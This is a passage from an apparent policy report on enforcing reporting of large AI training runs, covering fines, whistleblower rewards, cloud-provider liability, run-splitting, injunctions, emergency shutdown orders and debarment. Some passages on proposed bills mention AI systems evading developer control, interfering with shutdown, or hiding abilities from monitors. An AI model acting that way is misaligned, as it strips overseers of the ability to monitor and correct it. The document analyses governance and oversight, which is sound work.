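The deadlines have to be much shorter than BIS's 180 days. A developer could have seven days after discovering a missed report to send a short notice with the run's size and location, and 30 days to send the rest. If an honest miscount caused the missed report, meeting both deadlines would cancel the penalty.

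A developer that confessed to deliberate concealment would pay back its gain plus 10 percent of the maximum fine. For the hypothetical developer with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.95 billion if Congress sets it at 3 percent of revenue. If the developer gained $50 million by hiding a run, confessing would cost $245 million, about half of the $488 million it would expect to pay if it stayed silent and had a 25 percent chance of being caught. If it gained $500 million, confessing would cost $695 million, and it would confess only if it thought the chance of being caught was above about 36 percent.

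The law should deny this discount to a developer that has hidden another run in the past three years or has deleted its logs. A developer that confesses after the seven days should still get a smaller discount, because otherwise it would have no reason to come forward late. The company's credit shouldn't protect an executive who ordered the concealment, because she could then use the company's money to avoid her own punishment.

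### A race to report

Rewards for insiders can make confessing cheaper for a company than hiding a violation. Suppose 20 people know that a developer has hidden a run, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports is 64 percent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 88 percent. If the government punishes half the runs it hears about, the reward raises the developer's chance of punishment from 32 to 44 percent. The developer that gained $500 million should now confess, because 44 percent is above its 36 percent threshold.

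The company's option to confess also pressures insiders to report early. Under the chip bill, information earns a reward only if the Commerce Department doesn't already know it from another source. An engineer who waits for the fine to grow may lose her reward if the company confesses first.

Antitrust enforcers create the same kind of race among cartel members by offering leniency to the first company that confesses. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), found that the number of cartels discovered rose after the Justice Department strengthened its program in 1993, then fell below its earlier level. He interpreted this as a sign that the department was catching more cartels and that companies were forming fewer. A cartel member has to worry that another company will report it, but if a developer trains on its own chips, its employees may be the only people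 who could do so. Without rewards for those employees, credit for self-disclosure would be a much weaker incentive to confess.

Whistleblower rewards and self-disclosure credit can also conflict. If the engineer goes straight to the government and the developer pays the full $1.95 billion, her share is at least $195 million. If she tells her manager and the company discloses the violation and pays $695 million, her share could be as little as $70 million, or nothing if the company gets all the credit for the information. This gives her a reason not to report the violation internally, even when the company would have corrected it at once. Capping awards at $20 million would remove most of this difference, since both the $195 million and $70 million shares would exceed the cap.

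The law would still have to treat an employee who reports internally as the source of what the company discloses. The SEC does this if the employee also goes to the SEC within 120 days. Under a matching Justice Department rule, a company can still qualify for the best terms if it discloses within 120 days of an internal report, even if the employee has already contacted prosecutors. Both periods are too long for a training run, and 14 days would be more sensible.

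The race to report first depends on employees knowing there is something to report. Hundreds of people may work on a large run, but perhaps only a few lawyers and executives know whether the company filed the notice. Congress could require each developer to give its technical staff and contractors a list of the runs it has reported, with their approximate sizes. Any engineer whose project was missing from the list would know that the company had broken the law.

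## Should the cloud provider or the developer answer for an unreported run?

The developer should be liable for failing to report the run, and the cloud provider for failing to report its largest customers. A developer that rents its chips knows what it is training, while the provider knows how many chips it has rented out, to whom and for how long. The provider should also be liable for the unreported run, but only if it knew about the run or ignored clear signs of it. No American law divides the duty this way. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois penalize developers, while a BIS rule of November 2026 covers whoever supplies or controls the chips.

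### Who knows what

A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, who pays, and how much power the chips draw. From this it can calculate the most computation the customer could have performed. It usually can't see the model, and it may not know whether the chips are training one or answering users' questions. It also can't see what the customer rents elsewhere. The developer knows the model, its purpose and the total computation across every site.

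Lawyers and economists often favor placing liability on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, an idea Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). When a run goes unreported because of an honest miscount, that party is the developer, whose engineers can add up the operations at almost no cost.

The principle gives no single answer when a developer deliberately conceals a run. The developer could still prevent the breach by sending an email, but it has decided not to, so it matters who else could expose the run. If the developer rented one large cluster, the provider probably could. If it used its own building, there may be no provider. If it used several clouds, each provider has only part of the evidence.

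A provider also gains less than a developer from an unreported run. If a provider earns a 20 percent profit on a $140 million rental and would lose the customer by reporting the run, it gains $28 million by keeping quiet. At a 25 percent chance of detection, a loss of just over $112 million would deter it. At the same chance of detection, a developer avoiding a delay that would certainly cost it $500 million would have to face a loss of more than $2 billion.

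### Four rules and five training runs

Lawmakers could hold only the developer liable, hold only the provider liable, give each a separate duty, or make them jointly liable, which would let the government collect the whole penalty from either one.

| Training run | Developer only | Provider only | Separate duties | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rented cluster | A silent developer may go unnoticed | Provider sees the size but may not recognize training | Officials can compare two reports | Provider may pay for a customer's lie |
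| Developer's own data center | Works as well as any rule | Nobody is liable | Developer files both reports | Same as developer only |
| Chips rented through a reseller | Developer still knows the total | Original provider may know only the reseller | Reseller must identify its customer | Original provider may pay for a stranger's silence |
| Foreign customer of a US provider | Fine may be hard to collect | US provider is within reach | Provider's report does most of the work | US provider probably pays |
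| Run split among three providers | Developer knows the total | No provider sees 10^26 operations | Works if providers report smaller amounts | Each provider may pay for what it couldn't see |

Joint liability could encourage a provider to help hide a run, even though it looks like the strictest rule. If the provider discovers in the second month of a run that its customer lied, reporting the lie could expose the provider to the whole fine. Under separate duties, the provider protects itself by reporting. The developer knows this, so a smaller fine should be enough to deter it.

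BIS's September 2024 proposal would have required reports from both cloud providers and developers, but a provider's report that it owned a cluster would not necessarily have shown who was renting it.

The provider's duty should fall on whoever controls the chips. Some data center owners supply only the building and electricity to tenants who bring their own chips, so the owners can see little of what their tenants do beyond how much power they use.

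### The 2024 customer-identification proposal

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a separate rule for cloud providers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make foreign resellers do the same. A provider would also have had to report a transaction when it had "knowledge" that the deal could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal was aimed at foreign hackers, so an American developer renting from an American cloud company would not have triggered a report.

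The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction behind a violation. A provider that failed to report a $140 million rental could arguably have faced a fine of $280 million.

Until the Commerce Department set its own test, Executive Order 14110 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster in a single data center. A developer might have avoided the rule by splitting its work among smaller clusters in, for example, three cities and arguing that none of its cloud providers had anything to report.

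AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and BIS does not appear to have finalized it since. President Trump removed the instruction behind the AI reports when he revoked Executive Order 14110, but the identity checks rest on a separate order he signed on January 19, 2021.

### SB 1047's small fines for cluster operators

SB 1047, the California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered domestic customers too. Its June version would have required cluster operators to have written procedures for any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. The final bill would have had them record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Operators would have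 had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request, but not to report a suspicious customer on their own initiative.

The final bill capped an operator's fine at $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. These amounts seem reasonable for a minor violation such as a missing phone number. But $50,000 is less than 0.2 percent of the $28 million profit in the earlier example, so it would not deter a provider that knowingly helped a customer hide a run.

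### Who is liable under BIS's November 2026 rule?

Companies in China that could not legally buy the most advanced American chips had been renting them in data centers elsewhere, especially in Southeast Asia. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim rule that BIS released on November 16, 2026, restricts this practice. It took effect three days later, although BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

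A supplier now needs a license to send covered chips to a foreign data center if it has "knowledge" that the center provides or will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers far smaller customers than a training-run law would.

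Companies other than the chip supplier can also be liable. If a data center later starts providing that much computing to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and whoever has the chips then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). A customer that only rents computing time does not need the license, but it can still be punished under the export regulations if it causes or aids a violation.

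"Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, so a supplier can't escape liability by avoiding the facts. It must ask how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies if the supplier has reason to know that a customer outside China is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one.

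This standard is more lenient than the one BIS applied to Seagate, which had to pay a penalty for an honest misreading of the law. A supplier that asked the right questions and was told convincing lies can argue that it never needed a license. That is sensible for a cloud provider, which depends on its customer for many of the facts.

The rule is less useful as a model of clear drafting. It gives data centers already serving restricted customers until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license, but it does not define the "significant volume" of computing that triggers this deadline. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a license when a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of a data center's computing. It advises companies that broke that rule to disclose the violation. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deals "contestable".

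Companies have good arguments against penalties for those past deals. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS in May 2025 described training AI models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a red flag for possible military uses, which is weaker than calling the training illegal. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, and that the House voted 369–22 in January to let BIS regulate and penalize remote access. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. BIS can answer that it is regulating where the chips go, not the cloud service, but a company could reasonably have read the old rule differently.

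The new rule also doesn't cover chips in American data centers, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company can therefore rent a cluster in Virginia without triggering the rule, whereas the January 2024 proposal would have required the provider to check that customer's identity.

### Splitting a run to stay under the threshold

Suppose a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three providers. Each supplies about 28 million chip-hours, worth $56 million at $2 an hour, and sees only 4 × 10^25 operations. The developer doesn't need a fast connection between the sites, because it can train at one provider, copy the unfinished model to the next and continue there. If the files take up 15 terabytes, an ordinary 10-gigabit link can copy them in under four hours.

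BIS's November rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", which share resources and operate as a single pool. This makes it harder for one operator to divide a large cluster into several small ones on paper. The rule probably doesn't cover three unrelated providers that a developer uses one after another.

The law on cash deposits is a better model. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must combine several smaller ones if they know the same person made them on the same day. A separate statute, 31 U.S.C. 5324, makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, or to help somebody do so. It applies even if the person uses several banks and none of them has anything to report. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

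An AI law could combine the same two ideas:

> Operations belong to the same training run if they produce or modify the same model, regardless of who owns the chips or when the work takes place. Nobody may divide a run, or help divide one, to avoid a report.

The first sentence matters more, because the developer would have to report the total whatever its reason for using three providers. The FRONTIER Act already counts later modifications as part of the original run. The second sentence would allow a larger penalty for deliberately splitting a run, and cover a provider that suggested doing so.

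Officials still need a way to detect the split. Each provider could file a notice when a customer and its affiliates use more than about 7 million H100 chip-hours in any 12 months, or an equivalent amount on other chips. That much computing costs about $14 million and is enough for roughly 10^25 operations. The agency would then receive three notices about the same customer and could add up the chip-hours. To avoid all notices, the developer would have to divide the run among about 12 providers or rent chips through shell companies. Many notices would concern customers that were only running finished models, so officials should treat a notice as a reason to check the developer's reports and not as an accusation.

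Laws against splitting transactions to avoid reporting can hurt innocent people. In 2013 the tax authorities seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small restaurant in Iowa, because she had repeatedly made cash deposits below the $10,000 reporting limit. Nobody accused her of any other crime. The government eventually returned the money, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures. A developer may likewise split a run among three providers because none has enough available chips. The extra penalty for splitting should therefore require evidence of intent, such as a message telling staff to keep each rental below the reporting limit.

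### A safe harbor for a deceived provider

A provider that has done reasonable checks should not pay for its customer's lie. The law could protect it with a rule like this:

> A provider owes no penalty for a customer's unreported run if it identified the customer and its owners, obtained a signed statement about the planned use, checked that statement against its own records, filed its own notices on time, and reported any serious mismatch to the agency within seven days of finding it.

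In the statement, the customer should disclose whether it is training a reportable model and whether it is using other providers for the same work. A developer that had already reported the run would give each provider the agency's receipt number to put on its notice. If the customer signed a false statement knowing that it would go to the government, prosecutors could also consider a charge under section 1001.

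Suppose a customer says it needs 50,000 chips to run a chatbot, but the chips draw nearly constant power day and night for 70 days, even though demand from users would normally rise and fall. At 40 percent utilization, the chips could have performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations in that time. The provider should ask for an explanation and tell the agency if the answer isn't convincing. The provider wouldn't need to read the customer's files or prove that a training run took place.

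The provider should have to prove that it made these checks, since it has the records. It would lose the protection if it knew about the run, deliberately avoided finding out, or helped to write the false statement. In those cases, the maximum penalty would be twice the rental price. On a $140 million contract that is $280 million, well above the $112 million needed to deter the provider. A provider that was merely careless should pay a smaller penalty for its own failure, not the developer's fine.

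Some of this is becoming normal practice. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centers to check who owns their customers, ask about model training, restrict resale, and reserve the right to audit or suspend a customer.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the January 2024 proposal, including its effect on personal and commercial privacy. The privacy concern is reasonable for a rule that covers anyone abroad who rents a single server. It is much weaker for a notice required only for $14 million or more of computing, since very few private individuals spend that much. SB 1047 also let operators accept a company's contact details in place of an employee's.

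Developers have a better privacy objection, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to companies that compete with their own AI models. A developer shouldn't have to describe an unreleased model to a rival. The receipt number mostly solves this problem, since the provider learns that a run is reportable but the technical details go only to the agency.

Providers also object to the cost of identity checks, which they told BIS would be substantial. They said they normally collected little more than an email address and a payment method. But a provider negotiating a $14 million contract probably knows its customer much better than that. If the extra checks took 100 hours at $200 an hour, they would cost $20,000, or about 0.14 percent of the contract.

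*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the proposal's goal but argued that its methods would be ineffective. A hacker with a stolen credit card may well get past an identity check. It is harder to spend tens of millions of dollars under a false identity. A real company can still act as a front, though, so providers need to check ownership.

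Foreign customers might move to foreign providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the AI-training reports until allies had adopted similar rules. Their advice is sensible for rules covering foreign customers, but it doesn't justify delaying a domestic law, because an American developer would have to report its run wherever it rented the chips.

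Providers that fear liability may also drop suspicious customers without telling the government. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, faces allegations of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bridge Data Centres removed the company from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after American officials began investigating. But a Megaspeed subsidiary was still renting 18 megawatts from another landlord, DayOne, when BIS put Megaspeed on its Entity List in November. DayOne then told its lenders that it would end the contracts within 90 days, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. Under a reporting law, a provider that ends a large contract because it suspects a hidden run should have to tell the agency. Otherwise, the customer may finish the run somewhere else.

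## Can a court or agency stop an unreported training run?

A court can order a developer to file a missing report, but it probably won't stop the training run unless the law makes the report a condition of training. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could halt a run if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but a missing report alone would rarely prove such a risk. The power to halt matters because a reportable run can finish in a month, long before a court decides on a fine.

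### When does a court order a company to stop?

A court does not automatically issue an injunction against a company that breaks the law. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a Supreme Court patent case, a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must ordinarily show that it has suffered an irreparable injury that money can't make up for, that the balance of hardships between the two sides favors an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

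A training run could end before a trial, so the government would usually need a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case is pending. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the government must show that it is likely to win the case and that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, without the injunction. It must also show that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an injunction.

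*Winter* arose from missing paperwork. The Navy was training sonar crews off southern California without having prepared an environmental impact statement, and conservation groups argued that the sonar injured whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, because the public interest in realistic training outweighed the possible harm. It also noted that a judge could order the Navy to prepare the statement without restricting the training.

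The government would have similar trouble stopping a training run over a missing report. Officials have lost information, but a late report would restore most of it. Their best argument is that they need notice to prepare before the model exists, and a late report can't restore the lost preparation time. That is a good reason to order the developer to report immediately, but it justifies stopping the training only if the developer seems likely to defy that order or finish the run before complying.

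Some courts used to presume irreparable harm when an agency sued under a statute that allows injunctions. That presumption has been harder to rely on since *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court required the National Labor Relations Board to meet the ordinary test for an injunction because Congress had not clearly replaced it.

### How Congress could change the test

Congress can leave judges little discretion over whether to order a halt to illegal activity. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Tennessee Valley Authority had nearly finished a dam that would have destroyed the habitat of the snail darter, an endangered fish. The Endangered Species Act forbade federal agencies to jeopardize endangered species. The Supreme Court held that work on the dam had to stop, even though Congress had spent more than $100 million on it, because Congress had already chosen to protect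 endangered species and judges could not override that choice.

The Court reached a different result in *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). Navy pilots practicing off Puerto Rico sometimes dropped bombs into the sea without the permit that the water-pollution law required. The trial judge told the Navy to apply for a permit but let the exercises continue, and the Supreme Court held that he had the power to do this. The law's purpose was clean water, and the bombs were not noticeably polluting it, whereas in the Tennessee case only a halt could save the fish.

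An unreported training run is closer to the bombing than to the dam. If a law requires only that developers report before they train, its purpose is to inform officials, and an order to file the report achieves that. A court would be much more likely to stop the run under a clause like this:

> No developer may continue a training run for which a required report is overdue. If a developer breaks this rule, the court shall order it to stop the run until it files the report. The government need not prove irreparable harm.

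The last sentence is necessary because judges can refuse an injunction even under a statute that says they "shall" grant one, as the Supreme Court held in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles*. The order would end when the developer filed the report, so the developer would control how long it lasted. An agency might try to prolong a halt by repeatedly demanding more detail. To prevent this, Congress could let the run restart once an executive has certified the report, and leave disputes about its contents for later.

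### The FRONTIER Act's ban on unregistered developers

One rule in the FRONTIER Act resembles this clause. Section 4(k) would bar a large developer from developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and section 4(j) would let the U.S. Attorney General seek an injunction "ensuring compliance". A court could therefore order a developer without a statement to stop training. But the statement doesn't mention training runs, so the developer could file one the next day and restart a run that officials still knew nothing about.

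The developer could also argue that the government must show irreparable harm, as the ordinary test requires. The U.S. House of Representatives text drops that requirement for lawsuits that enforce an emergency order under section 8, but section 4(j) has no such language. A judge would probably conclude that Congress meant to keep the requirement under section 4(j).

To show irreparable harm, the government's lawyers would want to argue that the model might be dangerous. But section 8(l) makes an emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The more urgent the lawyers make the danger sound, the more easily the developer can argue that the lawsuit seeks a restriction only an emergency order can impose. Section 8(l) does not cover state attorneys general, who could also sue under section 4(j).

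### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Imminent" means present or impending. As in SB 53, the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to contribute to that harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

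| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | A final order issued near day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

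The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there isn't time. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day can shorten the provisional stage to 37 days, because the Secretary then has 30 days to decide and the provisional order lapses a week later. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

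Except on some constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also bind affiliates and anyone else who knew of it and took part in the forbidden work, so the government could bind the cloud provider by sending it a copy.

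### Could silence alone justify an emergency order?

A court or agency probably can't stop an unreported training run. An order to stop the run has to describe the acts or circumstances that create the danger, and a missing report isn't evidence of what a model can do. The developer might have miscounted the run's computing operations or forgotten the deadline.

A developer's silence could still help justify an order when combined with other evidence. Suppose an engineer gives the Commerce Department test results showing that an unfinished model helped design a pathogen, and the developer has deleted its logs and won't answer questions. The test results would be the main basis for the order, while the silence would make it harder for the developer to argue that it had the danger under control. Outside verifiers for the very largest developers could also supply evidence, since the bill would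 give them 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. But if a developer hid a run completely, the government would lack the evidence needed to justify stopping the run.

A developer whose run had reached 6 × 10^25 operations could also argue that it didn't have a frontier model yet, because the bill defines one as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26. The government could reply that the bill lets the Secretary suspend "development" and defines a frontier developer partly as one that has "initiated the training" of such a model. Those words would mean little if unfinished models didn't count. The government's reading seems better, but Congress could remove the doubt by covering any model that the developer plans to train above the threshold.

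### Two other proposals

Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only for a near-term risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts describes the text as an early, private draft.

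Asking a judge first is a reasonable idea, even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over its own models. It can be quick, because in an emergency a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without waiting to hear from the other side. A company or a politician would also find it harder to pressure a judge than a cabinet secretary. The draft seems less useful against a hidden run, because it concerns release and use, and its danger threshold is as hard to meet as section 8's.

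The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down its system after a "covered incident", such as a loss of control or interference with a shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day.

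This bill would almost certainly not reach an unreported training run. It covers companies that offer a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and a model in training has no customers. A developer's failure to report a run isn't a covered incident either, although a model that hides its abilities from a monitoring system would cause one. The bill might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face that helped inspire it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while a covered incident must happen outside structured testing.

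| Proposal | Who orders the halt | What justifies it | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | A court | A large developer has no current disclosure statement | Yes, but only until the developer files one |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Perhaps not |
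| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | Almost certainly not |

### What would a halt cost?

A developer renting 100,000 chips at $2 to $3 an hour each would lose $4.8 million to $7.2 million for every day they sat idle. Newer chips may cost more, and at $5 an hour the loss would be $12 million a day. The table adds the profit lost from a later release, assumed earlier to be $250 million a month.

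| Length of halt | Idle chips | Delayed release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $4.8 million to $7.2 million | $8.3 million | $13 million to $16 million |
| 7 days | $34 million to $50 million | $58 million | $92 million to $109 million |
| 45 days | $216 million to $324 million | $375 million | $591 million to $699 million |
| 135 days | $648 million to $972 million | $1.1 billion | $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion |

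These totals are upper limits, since the chips could do other work and some customers would wait. Even so, a halt could be an effective way to make a company report, because a developer losing millions of dollars a day until it filed a cheap notice would have little reason to hold out.

The totals also show a weakness in section 8. If obeying an emergency order costs a developer $13 million to $16 million a day, a penalty of $10 million a day is cheaper, so a company that cared only about money might keep training and pay. Deterrence would therefore depend mostly on the threat of prison and a judge's power to punish contempt. The AI Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day would exceed the cost of obeying in this example.

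A mistaken halt would also be expensive, and the developer would probably bear the loss. A private plaintiff normally has to post a bond to cover the harm from a wrongful preliminary injunction, but the federal government doesn't. Judges should consider this when they weigh the hardships. It is also a good reason to prefer a halt that ends when the report arrives over one with a fixed length.

### Saved copies and foreign data centers

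Developers regularly save the state of an unfinished model in files called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. A halt therefore only delays a model, because the developer can restart from the last checkpoint. A developer that saves once an hour would lose at most an hour of computing, worth $200,000 to $300,000 on 100,000 chips. A court will more readily grant the government's request for a halt if the developer can resume training afterward.

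An order that named only one data center would be easy to evade, because the developer could copy the checkpoint to another cluster within hours and continue the run there. Section 8 addresses this by covering any model made by modifying the named model's weights, and any model trained largely on its outputs. An ordinary injunction should do the same. It should also require the developer to keep the checkpoints and logs as evidence, much as the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve weights and monitoring data.

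A court could order an American developer to stop an unreported training run even if the developer moved it abroad. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a federal court could order an American to stop selling counterfeit watches in Mexico. A judge could likewise fine a California company that continued its run in Malaysia after being ordered to stop. The reporting law would have to apply to foreign runs, and Congress should say so expressly, because courts otherwise presume that a statute applies only within the United States. A foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States could ignore such an order.

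### Mistakes and political pressure

A US government order has already led Anthropic to take a frontier model offline, though after release and not during training. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

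According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology but considered this concern vague and the result of a misunderstanding. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. The administration had not given an official explanation when House members from both parties demanded one the following week, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post.

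Section 8 would improve on this. The Secretary would have to tell the developer the basis for the order, disclose the supporting information at a hearing and notify Congress within three days. Its weak point is the first 45 days, when the department that issued the order would also hold the hearing and no court could check the evidence. The bill also requires publication only of final orders. Review by a judge within a week of the order being served would catch many mistakes without leaving a dangerous model running.

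In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that officials are unlikely to be able to use a shutdown power in time and are "far more likely" to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require instead of competing on safety. His point about speed is convincing for a two-day cyberattack but weaker for a training run of a month or more. A judge also doesn't need to understand how a model behaves to decide whether a report is missing.

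Misuse is a more serious worry, because an administration could halt a developer it disliked and ignore the same conduct by a friendly one. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by making section 8 the exclusive route, but officials could avoid that rule by giving a different reason. The June letter cited national security, and a future one could do the same without mentioning catastrophic risk. A halt based on a missing report leaves less room for favoritism, since the developer either filed the report or didn't. Officials could still choose which missing reports to pursue, so they should have to publish how many they found and what they did about each.

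### Would a halt violate free speech?

A developer might argue that stopping a run violates the First Amendment, because engineers express ideas in code or because a model's output is speech. Courts are particularly hostile to orders that block speech in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

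An order to stop a training run until the developer files the required report does not depend on what the model might output. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing a bookstore where customers were engaging in prostitution, even though the closure would also stop the sale of books. A missing report similarly gives the government a reason unrelated to speech for stopping a training run.

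The developer could also object that the law forces it to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The court thought the reports would force companies to take positions on controversial subjects. The same objection should be much weaker against a training report, because a confidential computing total is a plain fact.

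A retaliation claim would be much stronger. Anthropic has made one against the Pentagon, which labeled the company a supply-chain risk in 2026. According to MeriTalk, a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, while an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the restrictions.

Section 8 could delay a retaliation claim. It lets courts immediately hear challenges to the constitutionality of the section itself or of the Secretary's authority, but a developer alleging retaliation would be challenging a particular order. On a strict reading, the developer would have to wait up to 45 days for a judge. Courts might resist that reading, since *Webster v. Doe* (1988) requires very clear language before a statute bars constitutional claims. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting the district court in Washington hear any constitutional challenge to a provisional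 order within a few days.

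## Can a developer be barred from federal contracts or exports for not reporting?

Federal agencies could probably debar a developer for lying about a training run, but not for filing a notice two weeks late. Debarment excludes a company from new federal contracts for a set period. BIS could go further with a denial order, the export ban it suspended in Seagate's case, but only if Congress made the reporting duty part of export law. For a large developer, three years of debarment would probably cost less than a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue. A denial order could cost far more, so the government would be less likely to keep it in force.

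### How debarment works

Agencies may give contracts only to "responsible" companies. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026) lets an agency's debarring official exclude a company from new contracts across the executive branch. The official needs one of the causes listed there and may exclude a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company.

| What the developer did | Cause for debarment under the present rules |
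|---|---|
| Filed a notice two weeks late | Almost certainly none |
| Hid a run by filing nothing | Only the catch-all, for conduct serious enough to affect its "present responsibility" |
| Lost a civil case over a false report | Civil judgment for making false statements |
| Pleaded guilty to lying about a run | Conviction for making false statements |

The judgment can come from any court with jurisdiction, so a California ruling that a developer misled the public about its safety framework could plausibly lead to federal debarment.

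Even when there is a cause for debarment, the official has to consider whether the company is responsible now, and the company must show that it is. It helps if the company reported the violation itself, cooperated, disciplined the people involved and improved its controls. A developer that hid a run last year but has since filed the report and replaced the executive in charge would have a good chance of avoiding debarment. Debarment is therefore a weak punishment for past concealment, but it puts real pressure on a developer that still refuses to report.

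A company is excluded from new contracts as soon as the official sends a notice of proposed debarment, though it then has 30 days to respond. If there is no conviction or judgment and the company genuinely disputes the facts, it can call witnesses and question the agency's. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years. In urgent cases, the official can suspend a company immediately on "adequate evidence" while an investigation continues. A suspension normally lasts up to a year unless legal proceedings begin.

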